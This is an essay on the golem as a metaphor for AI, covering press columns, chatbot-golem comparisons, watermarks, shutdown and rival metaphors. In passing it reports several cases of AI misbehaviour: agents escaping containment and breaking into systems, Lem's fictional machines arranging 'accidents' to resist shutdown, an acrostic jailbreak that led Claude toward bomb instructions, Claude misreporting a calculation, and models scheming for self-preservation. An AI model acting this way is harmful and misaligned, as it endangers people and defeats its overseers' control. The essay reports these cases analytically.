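The golem in the closing paragraph is the household servant whose rabbi forgets to remove the slip of paper, much as in Kohn's 1834 novel. Szentgyörgyi adds that it enjoys destroying things, and contrasts the pious rabbi with the much less saintly scientists, executives, politicians and generals in charge of AI. The golem makes a good ending, but the case against the data centres would stand without it. The newspaper illustrated the column with an 1899 drawing of the rabbi and his golem and an AI-generated picture of the same pair.

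Three days later the Polish weekly Polityka published a piece about a golem that is a supercomputer instead of a clay figure. Orliński (2026), in *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata. Lem już to opisał* ("AI, or end-of-the-world scenarios. Lem has already described it"), began with the reasonable complaint that people look at a chatbot's small window and can't imagine how it could hurt them, and that the researchers who issue warnings avoid the question. Orliński found an answer in *Golem XIV*, by the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, who wrote its introduction in 1973 and published the whole book in 1981. It consists mainly of lectures that the supercomputer gives to its supervisors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in about 2026.

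InoSMI, a Russian site that translates the foreign press, published the article on 11 October as *Он убьет нас всех* (2026) ("He will kill us all"). In this account of the plot, the American army wants a computer to command its troops, because human officers waste seconds that decide battles when they have to read the machine's advice and pass on an order. The project begins to go wrong around 2023.

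The story reached Moscow's nationalist paper Zavtra the same month. Vladimir Ovchinsky, in *Цифровой Голем* ("Digital Golem"), credited Polityka and repeated long stretches of the translation almost word for word. In the story, Golem XIV insults generals and senators for their incompetence. Other machines stop communicating with people and keep working, but nobody knows on what. A team sent to disconnect one can't get into the building. Some opponents of AI plan to blow the machines up, but their car brakes by itself, their radios fail and they fall ill, and each mishap looks like an accident.

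Lem's story keeps little of the legend beyond a protector that stops taking orders. It has no rabbi or holy letters, and Lem turned the name into an acronym (General Operator, Longrange, Ethically Stabilized, Multimodelling) decades before Harris and Raskin did something similar. Orliński needs the story to help readers picture how a machine without a body might defend itself, though Lem doesn't explain how the computers arrange the accidents. Orliński also suggests, perhaps jokingly, that Lem partly inspired the researchers' warnings, citing Lem's popularity in Silicon Valley and the fact that two leading AI researchers are Polish.

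Ovchinsky uses the golem as something closer to a headline. The column was prompted by a report in The Lancet, a medical journal, in which a commission of 35 experts listed 17 catastrophic threats and judged that two of them, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, could wipe out humanity. The commission put the possible loss from malicious AI at about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, roughly as much as from obesity, although the forecasters it worked with disagreed widely about the risk. Lem's computer illustrates a different danger from malicious use, because it acts for itself instead of being used by people to do harm.

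The most thorough use of the legend came from Prague, in the column *Moderní technologie se stále více vymykají kontrole. Nikdo k nim nemá šém* ("Modern technologies are slipping further out of control. Nobody has the shem for them"), published on 20 November (Pehe, 2026). The *shem*, Hebrew for "name", brings the golem to life. In a much-loved Czech film it is a small ball that fits into a hollow in the golem's forehead, and whoever puts it there commands the golem. The emperor tries and fails, but a baker succeeds and uses the golem's energy in a bakery for the benefit of ordinary people.

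Pehe also retells the legends of the forgotten Sabbath, when the rabbi ends the golem's rampage by pulling out the shem, and of the golem in the synagogue's attic. Somebody tames the golem every time, but Pehe argues that nobody can tame AI, because nobody has the shem. None of the other columnists uses the legend to show how the present differs from it. The Washington Examiner article on Jewish myth presents the ability to stop the golem as reassuring, since its golem depends on a creator "able and willing to terminate its existence".

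Some of Pehe's evidence suits the image well. During the summer OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had got out of a closed experiment and broken into other people's systems, and Anthropic and Meta then reported similar incidents. Trump, in Pehe's account, first said that he himself was the guarantee of safety, and later that America could not regulate AI without losing the race to China. (In that case the trouble is partly that the people who might hold a shem don't want one.)

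But Pehe also discusses a breakdown of American air traffic that cancelled more than 11,000 flights, reportedly after technicians tried to replace an old router at a small airport in Arkansas. A part failed in a system that had grown too complicated, which is different from a servant running wild. Pehe connects the breakdown to the golem by drawing on Martin Heidegger and Václav Havel, who both feared that technology would escape human direction. By then his golem stands for modern technology in general, and it is hard to say what taking out the shem would involve.

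*Skutečný příběh golema* ("The true story of the golem"), published in the Czech weekly *Reflex* in June, uses AI as a reason to revisit the legend, but its subject is the golem's own history. Readers learn that there were several golems, that one could be a woman, and that they originally had nothing to do with Prague or Rabbi Loew.

### Whose golem?

Jews make the golem in the legend, so calling AI a golem out of control makes it easy for antisemites to ask whether Jews are behind AI. Watchdogs, scholars and established newspapers have documented antisemitic talk about golems and, separately, antisemitic talk about AI, but none appears to have documented an antisemite calling AI a golem.

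The best-known golem remark came from Richard Spencer, an American white nationalist. In a 2016 speech he wondered whether mainstream journalists were people or "soulless golem, animated by some dark power". He did not mention Jews. The Forward's *How Richard Spencer Created a New Alt-Golem* explains that listeners quickly made the connection because the golem is traditionally a Jewish creation, and CNN ran a banner about Spencer questioning whether Jews are people. Literary Hub's *In the Age of Trump, Reclaiming the Golem as a Symbol* defends CNN's reading because Spencer was drawing on the old charge that Jews control the media. It responds to him by reclaiming the golem as a symbol of Jewish resistance.

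GNET (2024), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, described a meme from the message board 4chan. The meme accused Jewish "globalists" of using AI to gain totalitarian power and urged people to wreck society to stop them. GNET does not use the golem to explain the meme. The American Jewish Committee's *Translate Hate Glossary* (2024) has entries for "globalist" and "creatures" but none for "golem".

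Portuguese Jewish News' *Universal anti-Jewish hatred now evolves into "supernatural claims"* comes closest to reporting the combination, but it is weak evidence. It warns of a "new anti-Jewish theory" that Jews have created a monster, a modern golem, which has run amok, but names nobody who holds the theory. It mentions AI only as a way for everyone to look up terms that once belonged to learned Jews. It also presents as Jewish history the story that the Maharal's golem attacked innocent people all over Prague, which does little to counter the theory.

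According to Gelbin, German Romantic writers made the golem a sign of "an assumed Jewish essence", combining the medieval image of the uncanny Jew with their own fear of the industrial age. The name "Altman's Golem" carries some risk of evoking the same stereotype. Laywine and Simon mean it as a reminder of responsibility, but Altman is Jewish, and outside their chapter the phrase presents a Jewish businessman as the master of a monster.

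Jewish complaints about outsiders borrowing the golem for AI are just as hard to find. Mitch Marcus objected to the comparison no matter who made it. Kriss's line that "Gentiles and idiots" think a golem is a lump of clay brought to life by a magic word is part of the persona he adopts in the essay. Jewish Review of Books' *What They Talk About When They Talk About Golems* was about golems in political talk around the alt-right, and the magazine's editor was tempted to say that Steve Bannon, Trump's strategist, saw the movement as a golem, "earthbound and unlovely but useful". Arthur Herman reviewed Rosen's book for Commentary, which the American Jewish Committee founded, and said at the start that he was not Jewish. He had been fascinated by the golem since he learned about the 1920 German film in junior high school, because he thought any bookish teenager would want a strong, silent protector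 against bullies.

It would be hard to treat the legend as exclusively Jewish in any case, because Christian writers helped shape the runaway golem story that most of these columnists borrowed.

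## How far does a chatbot resemble a golem?

A chatbot most resembles a golem in that letters bring it to life and people want tireless, unpaid work from it. It differs most in its ability to speak, which most golems lack. Mitch Marcus, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Pennsylvania, thought this difference so important that he called ChatGPT the golem's opposite. He also thought such programs could not do logic, but that claim is now out of date.

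| Feature | The golem | A language model in 2026 | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material | Clay, in one body | A file of numbers, in many copies | Weak |
| Letters | The maker recites a known formula | Software adjusts the numbers to fit other people's writing | Good, if taken loosely |
| Speech | Usually none | Fluent | Poor, except for Jeremiah's golem |
| Understanding | Enough to follow orders | Enough to prove hard theorems; people dispute whether it is understanding | Unclear |
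| Obedience | Complete and literal | Usual, with refusals and surprises | Partial |
| Growth | Daily, in Chelm | None after training, but successors are stronger | Fits the series, not the single model |
| Stopping it | Erase a letter or remove a slip of paper | Possible on the company's own servers, not once the file is public | Depends on who has the file |
| Purpose | Proof of power, protection or chores | Paid services | Good for the household servant |

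### Clay and letters

Eleazar of Worms, a German Jewish mystic who died around 1238, told golem-makers to knead fresh mountain soil in running water, according to *The Golem: Past, Present, and Future*, a collection of translated texts in the online library Sefaria. It is harder to say what a language model's clay is, because a model isn't tied to the silicon of any particular chip, and a company can run thousands of copies in different buildings at once. Before training, the model's numbers are random and it produces gibberish, so it is a golem in the Psalm's sense of something unformed.

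The letters are a better match. In *Sefer Yetzirah*, God creates every living thing by combining the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet. Eleazar's golem-maker recites the 231 possible pairs of different letters (22 × 21 ÷ 2), though the commentary that Dauber quotes has 221. In his 1965 speech at Rehovot, Scholem said that the new golem, the computer, needed only two signs, 0 and 1, and that everything could be translated into them.

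Eleazar's formula assigns each pair of letters to a part of the body. Abulafia warned that anyone who mispronounced a letter would injure his own matching limb. Shragge likens the incantations to a programming language. The comparison works for ordinary software, because a programmer can usually point to the line that does a particular job, but nobody can do this with the billions of numbers in a language model. Most of the text that shaped those numbers came from people who did not know they were helping to build one.

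### A homework exercise

Marcus drew three contrasts between the golem and ChatGPT in his 2023 essay for Reconstructing Judaism. The golem could think, plan and act but could not speak, and it had the word "truth" on its forehead. ChatGPT speaks, does nothing he would describe as thinking, and works by probabilities in which truth plays no part. To explain why, he showed readers how to build a small language model, an exercise he had set his students for about 15 years.

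The chance that "time" follows "upon a" is the number of times "upon a time" occurs in a large collection of text, divided by the number of times "upon a" occurs. If "upon a" occurred 1,000 times and "upon a time" 600 times (invented figures), the chance would be 0.6. The same calculation works for every pair of words and every word that might follow.

To generate text, the program starts with "once upon" and picks the next word at random, with likelier words coming up more often. Suppose it gets "a". It then looks up "upon a", gets "time", looks up "a time", and carries on. With counts from Shakespeare's works, looking up pairs of words gave lines like "This shall forbid it should be branded, if renown made it empty". Three-word sequences gave more natural lines, such as "It cannot be but so". Four-word sequences gave almost the original text, presumably because most of them occur only once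 in Shakespeare and so have only one continuation.

Longer sequences need bigger tables. A vocabulary of 5,000 words gives 25 million possible pairs and 125 billion possible triples. Marcus stops at triples, but a table of ten-word sequences would need about 10³⁷ rows. A collection of a trillion words could fill at most a trillion of those rows, so for almost any ten words a user typed, the program would have to divide zero by zero.

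ChatGPT therefore can't be a table of counts. Marcus acknowledges this, saying that ChatGPT adds "very powerful mathematical tricks", including a neural network that can draw on thousands of earlier words. But he then reasons as if it were still counting when he writes that, because it only predicts the next word, "it follows that it can't reason, and it certainly can't do logic". This doesn't follow, because "predicts the next word" describes the program's output and doesn't specify how the program computes it. To continue "317 times 24 is" correctly, a program whose training text didn't include the answer has to do some multiplication.

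### Planning a rhyme and proving a theorem

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, while it completed a rhyme. The first line ended in "grab it", and the researchers found that the model had planned to rhyme it with "rabbit" before it began the second line. They had expected it to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

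Researchers at Anthropic asked one of the company's models for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated a representation of Texas and then went from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". A program that had merely memorised the question and its answer would not have done so. Anthropic has an interest in making its product look clever, and the method captures only part of the computation even for a short prompt. Still, the matching change in the answer is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

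Marcus expected ChatGPT to struggle with a word problem in which Alice has two apples, Bob steals one and Cheryl eats the other, unless its training text contained many similar problems. In 2022, a Google model had already answered about three-quarters of such questions correctly, before it was trained on its own solutions. Marcus could have replied that the model's training text contained many similar problems.

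That reply doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis says, roughly, that prime numbers are distributed as if each number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, apart from a small statistical error. (Around a million, the chance is about one in 14.) On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

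A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made fun of "stochastic parrots", the phrase that Marcus had borrowed from Bender and her co-authors. Some readers missed the joke and told him off for insulting the models.

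In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Gary Marcus (2026; a different Marcus) stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and thought no current AI could have done it alone. This is a fair correction to the headlines, but the claim about logic still fails because Claude had to produce valid steps. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

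De Toffoli and Duede raise a more philosophical objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and they deny that the AI proofs meet this definition. Their definition may be right about what mathematicians want, but it does not bear on whether a machine can do logic, which is what Lean checks.

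Near the end of his essay, Mitch Marcus makes a suggestion that holds up better than his sentence about logic. He suggests a system in which language models each do a small part of a task and other programs check the results. He thought it might work where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. This fairly describes a model writing proofs in Lean, which checks them.

Alpöge also published no readable paper on the proof, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas and explain them in their own way. Until then, they have a machine that reasoned correctly but can't explain its reasoning in terms they can follow. That is closer to Marcus's silent, thinking golem than to the talkative, thoughtless chatbot he contrasted it with.

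### Does a chatbot really speak?

The golem in Marcus's essay is cleverer than most. Medieval and early modern texts contain little evidence that golems think, and in Yiddish a *goylem* is a fool. In a 1560 prayer book commentary, Rabbi Naftali Zvi Herz mentions speech "together with intelligence" and writes that a man can make a creature with *Sefer Yetzirah* but only God can make it speak. On this view, speech and intelligence go together, and the mute golem lacks both. Modern authors credit the golem with more intelligence. Elie Wiesel, in his 1983 retelling, gave the Maharal's golem "intuition and intelligence". In Evolve's podcast interview *Chat GPT, Artificial Intelligence and Jewish Ethical Wisdom* (2023), Marcus describes the golem as sentient enough to go berserk from loneliness.

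In the same interview he explains why a golem can't talk. God created the world through speech, so speech is the power to create. People have that power, but they can't pass it on to what they make. Hendel, an emeritus professor of Hebrew Bible at Berkeley, gave Global Voices a similar explanation and suggested that the counterpart in AI might be the lack of a soul or self-consciousness.

If the theological explanation of the golem's silence is right, nobody should be able to build a machine that talks. Marcus avoids this problem by denying that a chatbot's words mean anything. He calls it "a very complicated case of ventriloquism", in which readers supply the meaning because they are used to words having somebody behind them. But he uses "speech" in two senses. His warning assumes that speech needs a speaker who means it, which would make ChatGPT as mute as the golem and not its opposite,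 as his title implies. The title works only if fluent answers count as speech, and then ChatGPT has done what the golem never could, which casts doubt on the theological explanation.

Some writers defend the looser sense. Anselin (2026), in *Robots parleurs*, reviews a book by the French philosopher Thibaut Giraud, who opens by claiming that we have lost our monopoly on language. Anselin writes that the models seem to build an internal representation of what they are talking about. The Texas experiment also suggests this, but having a representation of Texas is far from meaning something by a sentence.

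The question hardly matters for Rabbi Zeira's purposes, since his test needed only an answer. Speech also changes what people can do with the creature. According to the Aish essay, the golem "cannot be reasoned with, persuaded, or taught", whereas people can correct a chatbot by arguing with it. They can also persuade it to do things its makers tried to prevent.

### What remains of the point about truth

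Marcus asked the 24 May 2023 version of ChatGPT to write his biography. It got his field and some of his contributions right, then gave him a doctorate from Stanford, though his is from MIT, and a first job at the University of Texas at Austin. He explained that academic biographies usually mention a doctorate at this point, so the program filled the gap with a likely university. He concluded that training a model only on accurate text wouldn't help, because the model would learn which words go together, not which facts are true.

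The claim that truth "cannot play any part" is now too strong. The researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that a signal for familiar names overrides this. The model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When the researchers switched on the signal manually, the model answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Something similar may have produced ChatGPT's claim that Marcus has a Stanford doctorate, although ChatGPT is another company's model and had more information about him than his name.

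*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A model may therefore detect some gaps in its knowledge, as a thermostat detects temperature, and still give a false answer.

One reason models make things up, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), is that training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with one chance in four of being right scores a quarter of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by saying "I don't know". If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would lose half a point on average (¼ − ¾), so "I don't know" would score better. Kalai and colleagues want the makers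 of existing tests to change the scoring in this way.

Marcus's complaint therefore holds only in a weaker form. A language model can track truth to some extent, but a fluent sentence is no evidence that it has done so. Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number when Anthropic could find no trace of any calculation. In mathematics, too, the guarantee that a result is correct comes from the proof checker. Aaronson noted in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, while several without one had.

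The golem's link to truth in this contrast is mostly a play on words, since a mute golem can neither lie nor tell the truth. *Emet*, Hebrew for "truth," is God's seal, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, and on the golem's forehead it helps keep the creature alive.

### Jeremiah's golem

At least one golem in the medieval sources does talk, and at some length. In a text from about 1170 to 1250, translated in *The Golem: Past, Present, and Future*, the prophet Jeremiah and his son Sira study *Sefer Yetzirah* for three years and make a man. On his forehead are the words "The LORD God is truth". With a knife in his hand, the man scrapes the aleph off *emet* ("truth"), so that the inscription means that God is dead. Jeremiah tears his clothes and asks why.

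The golem replies with a parable. An architect built houses and cities that nobody could copy, until two men persuaded him to teach them the trade. They then broke away and charged less, so people hired them instead and stopped honouring the architect. The golem says that now that Jeremiah and Sira have made a man as God did, people will say that these two are the only gods in the world. When Jeremiah asks what to do, the golem tells them to write the alphabets backwards on the earth. They do so, and he turns to dust.

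Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2022) used the legend of Jeremiah's golem in *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language*, a few months before most people had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT. In their version, taken from a work by Atlan, the golem warns Jeremiah that anyone who meets a stranger will be unable to tell whether God or Jeremiah made him. When Jeremiah asks what to do, the golem answers, "Undo me."

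In the version with the architect, the golem fears that the makers will take God's place, and the parable would suit an illustrator who has lost clients to a cheap image generator. In the 2022 paper's version, the golem fears that nobody will be able to tell a made person from a born one, and only this fear gives a reason for watermarks.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that language models don't work with meanings, but that people attribute thoughts and feelings to them even when they know they are talking to a machine. A man who had a chatbot imitate his dead girlfriend knew what it was, and it still affected him deeply. Grinbaum and Adomaitis want every sufficiently long machine-written text to carry a mark that doesn't disturb the reader but that anyone can find with a little effort.

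Grinbaum and Adomaitis base their design on a failed theory about the Bible. In 1994 three researchers claimed to have found the names and dates of later rabbis hidden at equal intervals among the 78,064 letters of Genesis. Critics found equally "significant" patterns in *War and Peace*. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that the Bible code doesn't exist, but suggest that engineers could create a real one. For example, a model might put an "o" at every 64th character. A text of 6,400 characters would have 100 such places. Chance would put an "o" in only six or seven of them, so an "o" in all 100 would be unmistakable.

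They did not test the proposed watermark, and it looks fragile. A short reply has too few words to show a pattern, and rewording a long one destroys the pattern. They admit that a watermark would not stop a chatbot from manipulating people or spreading falsehoods. Their golem asked Jeremiah to undo him, whereas they want the mark partly so that people won't give up the technology in confusion.

The golem already has a mark on its forehead. But Sefaria's *Middle Age Golem* quotes another medieval version in which *emet* is written there "as on the forehead of Adam", so the mark would not help anyone tell a golem from a human.

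### Orders, growth and wages

A golem carries out its orders to the letter. A chatbot is less obedient by design, because companies train it to refuse some orders, though its refusals can fail. In one test at Anthropic, a prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words and asked Claude to put the letters together and act on the result. Claude began to give bomb-making instructions. The researchers found that its tendency to finish a grammatical sentence helped keep it writing, and it refused only after reaching the full stop. Other systems have done more than anyone asked. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) counted AI agents breaking out of containment among the warning signs that computer scientists had once said would make them panic.

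The golem of Chelm grew a little every day, but a released language model stays the same however many people use it, because its parameters are fixed when training ends. Companies get a stronger model by training a successor, so the story describes a series of models better than any one of them. Rabbi Elijah could see his golem getting taller, but Beyond Berlin's *When AI builds itself, Prague's Golem awakens* quotes a warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", which would make an agreed pause hard to verify.

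The golem whose purpose is closest to a chatbot's is the servant in Leopold Weisel's *Der Golem* of 1847. Weisel writes that such servants don't eat or drink, need no wages, work tirelessly and give no answer when you scold them. A company could advertise an AI agent in the same terms, except that an agent does answer and uses electricity. Rava's man and the golem that guards the ghetto are much less like a commercial product.

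### Which letter to erase

Erasing the aleph can stop a golem because it has one body and one inscription, which somebody can reach. Even in the legends, this doesn't always work. Jeremiah's golem scrapes off his own aleph and keeps talking, and destroying him requires the alphabets in reverse.

Most people use models over the internet, while the file of numbers stays on servers that a company owns or rents. The company can stop the service quickly. Doing so is more like taking the slip of paper out of the golem's mouth than erasing the letter, since the file survives and the company can start the model again. To shut the model down for good, the equivalent of turning *emet* into *met*, the company would have to delete every copy of the file, including backups and any stolen ones.

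No single part of the model works like the golem's letter. If an engineer changed one of the model's numbers at random, probably nobody would notice. There is also no reliable counterpart to unmaking a golem by reciting the letters backwards. Developers can train a model to stop producing something, but this adds new adjustments on top of the old ones and may leave the knowledge in place.

Switching off a hosted model also does not undo what it has already done. If an agent has sent emails or changed files, somebody has to deal with the results, as somebody had to mop Pearl's kitchen. The company also has to be willing to switch the model off. The Maharal lost a day's chores each Sabbath, while a company that turns off its main product loses income and may lose customers to a rival.

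None of this helps once a company has published the model's weights, the numbers it runs on, or someone has leaked them. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the file and run a copy. The company can take down its own copy, websites can refuse to host the file, and a court can forbid people to pass it on. These measures make the model harder to get but don't stop existing copies from running. Someone with a copy can also train it to drop its refusals, or remove a watermark that depends on how the software picks words.

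A company that publishes a model therefore loses the golem maker's power to stop its creation by erasing a letter. Before publication, the company can still test the model, leave dangerous material out of its training, or keep it on its own servers. Afterwards, whoever holds a copy controls it, and the company would need thousands of strangers to cooperate to stop every copy.

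## What does the golem add to a warning, and does it move audiences?

Even if the golem fits AI badly, it gives people who warn about AI an old story to compare it with. They can use it to hint that a program might act by itself, and to remind listeners that somebody made the program and may be able to stop it. There is much less evidence that the golem moves audiences. The video of the talk "The A.I. Dilemma" has had millions of views, but the name "Gollem" seems to have spread little beyond it, and the people who coined it left it out of an essay they published 15 days after the talk.

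### What a speaker gains

Isaac Bashevis Singer presented computers and robots as modern examples of an old idea when he asked what they were "if not golems". Readers who knew the legend could guess what sort of trouble to expect. Harris wanted a familiar comparison like this in 2023, when he complained that AI lacked "grounding metaphors".

The golem helps a warning only when the audience knows what a golem is, and Harris had to explain it to a room of technologists. *Golems, auditors, and AI*, a 2026 blog post, introduces golems through Terry Pratchett's fantasy novel *Feet of Clay*, in which people treat them much like robots and a golem's "operating system" is on a piece of paper. The post still defines "golem" in brackets. With audiences like these, the speaker has to explain the golem as well as AI. Writers in Jewish newspapers have less of this problem.

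The golem also lets a speaker suggest agency without asserting it. Harris said he was "not saying that they're agentic", but he had just named the programs after a clay man who gets up and walks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations of why listeners so readily infer agency. One is that mistaking a windblown bush for a predator did our ancestors little harm, while missing a real predator could kill them, so people tend to see agents where there are none. Another is grammatical. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb gives the program the role of a speaker. The paper also cites the view that humanlike images spread because people find them easy to remember and pass on. A disclaimer is not easy to remember or pass on, and Harris's had disappeared by the time the chemistry story reached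 Senator Murphy's tweet.

Freire and colleagues prefer the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue a goal with some independence while people set its goals and limits. That definition nearly fits the golem that flooded Pearl's kitchen. The term is more exact than "golem" because it implies only a limited kind of agency, but newspapers would not use it in a headline.

Laywine and Simon's phrase "Altman's Golem" shows how the image can keep responsibility with a maker. Someone has to make a golem, so it is natural to ask who did. Other common images make that question easier to forget. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 Institute for Law & AI review of 55 analogies for AI, Matthijs Maas notes that calling AI a "black box" draws attention to how little people understand about it but can also hide the human decisions behind it.

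Finally, the golem implies that the maker can undo the work. Shragge wanted chatbots that run amok to "be rendered met", which makes closing a worldwide service sound as quick as erasing a letter. That helps anyone who wants an audience to act. In *The Narrow Path*, the edited text of a TED talk, Harris (2025) called the belief that something is inevitable a "self-fulfilling prophecy that breeds fatalism", and golem stories counter that fatalism well because somebody usually stops the creature. They may also reassure people too much, since nobody can recall a model after strangers have copied it.

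A careful writer can make use of the ways the golem differs from AI. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, argue that a metaphor can still clarify when people notice where it fails. In their example, "memorization", an actor learns a script on purpose, but the passages a language model memorises got no special treatment in training. Pehe's column in Prague used the golem in the same way, to make the point that the rabbi had a *shem* to take out and nobody has one for AI.

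### Parrots, aliens and other rivals

Maas lists 55 analogies for AI and what each emphasises to policymakers. The golem is not among them, though it would fit under several. These include "slave", meaning a thing that people fully own and direct; "our creation", which suggests the duties of a parent; and "supernatural entity", a force beyond human understanding or control. People would treat property, a child and a supernatural force very differently, which may be one reason writers who agree that AI is a golem disagree about what to do with it.

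The stochastic parrot suggests the least agency. According to Maas, it draws attention to bias, the imitation of intelligence and the technology's fixed limits. The blame falls on companies that market the system as able to think, and the remedy is to expect less of it and check its output. This is still good advice about false information, but the metaphor is a poor warning about a system that can break into other people's computers. The claim about fixed limits is also less convincing now that language models prove theorems.

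The alien is nearly the opposite. In an interview about his book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that AI is "not a tool, but an alien agent". This asserts the agency that Harris had been careful only to suggest. It also leaves out the maker, because aliens come from somewhere else. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) partly correct this in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a New York Times essay, by writing "We have summoned an alien intelligence." But most of the people included in that "we" had nothing to do with building GPT-4.

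A genie does exactly what it is told, so the blame falls on the person who made the wish. For AI, that means the customer more than the company, and the sensible response is to word the wish carefully. In the golem story of the flooded kitchen, Pearl and her husband share the blame, since she gave the careless order and he made the servant.

Pandora's box contains troubles rather than a creature, and troubles can do harm without having plans. In Frampton's column of September 2026, Zeus tells Pandora never to open the box, she opens it out of curiosity, and the world never fully recovers. The story is awkward for someone who wants readers to act, because they can do little once the box is open. The column's caption avoids this problem with a call to heed the warnings "Before AI fully escapes from its box", which implies a halfway stage that the myth doesn't have.

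The shoggoth with a smiley-face mask depicts deception. Maas classes it as "alien" and says that it emphasises inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deceptive behaviour. The blame lies with whoever fitted the mask, and making the system more polite would only improve the mask. In Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, however, an ancient race made the shoggoths to do its heavy labour, and they rebelled. This makes the original monster closer to the golem of Chelm than the meme suggests.

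Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* has a maker to blame as well, but his creature speaks, has grievances of his own and is never unmade.

| Image | Does it act for itself? | Who is to blame? | What can people do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golem | It follows orders, but can get out of hand | Its maker | Erase the letter |
| Stochastic parrot | No | Those who sell it as a thinker | Expect less and check its output |
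| Alien | Yes | Nobody, or the "we" who summoned it | Gain time and prepare |
| Genie | It grants wishes to the letter | The person who wishes | Wish carefully |
| Pandora's box | No, but its contents spread | Whoever opened it | Keep the lid on |
| Shoggoth | Yes, behind a mask | Whoever fitted the mask | Distrust the mask |

Of the six, only the golem has both a maker to hold responsible and a known way to stop it. It should therefore be the most useful to a speaker who wants companies to pay for damage or withdraw a product. It is less useful to a speaker who believes that nobody can stop AI once it is running, or that the problem is competition between companies.

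### What became of "Gollem"

The video had 3,390,320 views by April 2024, about a year after its release, according to a stored copy of its YouTube page. Its publisher, Center for Humane Technology, later put the total at 3.6 million, so about 94 per cent of the views came in roughly the first year. The view count doesn't measure how many people were still watching after 17 minutes, when Raskin introduced the name.

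The 20 comments on the stored page are mostly about other things. Roughly half are about getting more people to watch or discuss the video. One viewer wanted YouTube to pin it to everyone's feed, and another complained that people who said they had no time for an hour-long talk watched Netflix every day. Someone else admired the speakers' calm and the way they took turns.

"Gollem" appears in only one of the twenty comments, in a viewer's index of the talk, although other viewers did use images. One took up the "rubber band", Harris's image from the opening minutes for how the mind snaps back to normal life after thinking about AI, and described being pleasantly surprised to see grass and trees again. The teacher who showed the video in class compared the speakers to people warning that a bridge is out ahead. Another viewer, who thought the speakers' first rule too weak, wrote that adding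 rabbits to an ecosystem makes it a different ecosystem, not the old one plus rabbits. Twenty comments are too few to represent millions of views, but they are a fair sign that the name was not what struck people most.

The Center does not claim "Gollem" as a success either. It says the talk brought concepts such as "the AI race" and "systemic vulnerabilities" into mainstream conversation, but it leaves out "Gollem", the only one of the three terms that was new in 2023.

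Harris and Raskin had already left out the name "golem" in the New York Times essay they wrote with Harari, which appeared on 24 March 2023, the day the Center released the talk as a podcast. The essay compared AI to a plane with a ten per cent chance of crashing and referred to *The Matrix*, Plato's cave, Descartes's demon and Maya, the Buddhist idea of illusion. It also quoted "In the beginning was the word" but, like the talk, made no use of the letters that bring a golem to life. The essay's image of AI as an alien was probably Harari's, since he went on using it, and a newspaper essay has little room for an acronym that needs explaining.

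The essay also treats AI as an agent much more plainly than Harris did in his minute on the golem. In the essay, AI is "seizing the master key to civilization" and could make people pull the trigger by telling them the right story.

In April 2025 Harris gave the TED talk without Raskin or Harari, and again did not mention a golem. He borrowed a comparison of AI to "a country of geniuses" in a data centre from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Harris asked the audience to imagine a million of them, as able as Nobel Prize winners, who never sleep, eat or complain and who work for less than the minimum wage. Leopold Weisel had described golem servants in almost the same way in 1847, but Harris differs from him in calling the geniuses "deceptive, power-seeking, and unstable".

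Harris said that he used to be sceptical of stories about AI programs that lie or try to escape, but that recent tests had shown models doing such things. By 2025 he was ready to say that programs schemed to preserve themselves, so he no longer needed a golem to hint at it. (He did not give this as his reason, and he may simply have thought that the geniuses were easier to explain.)

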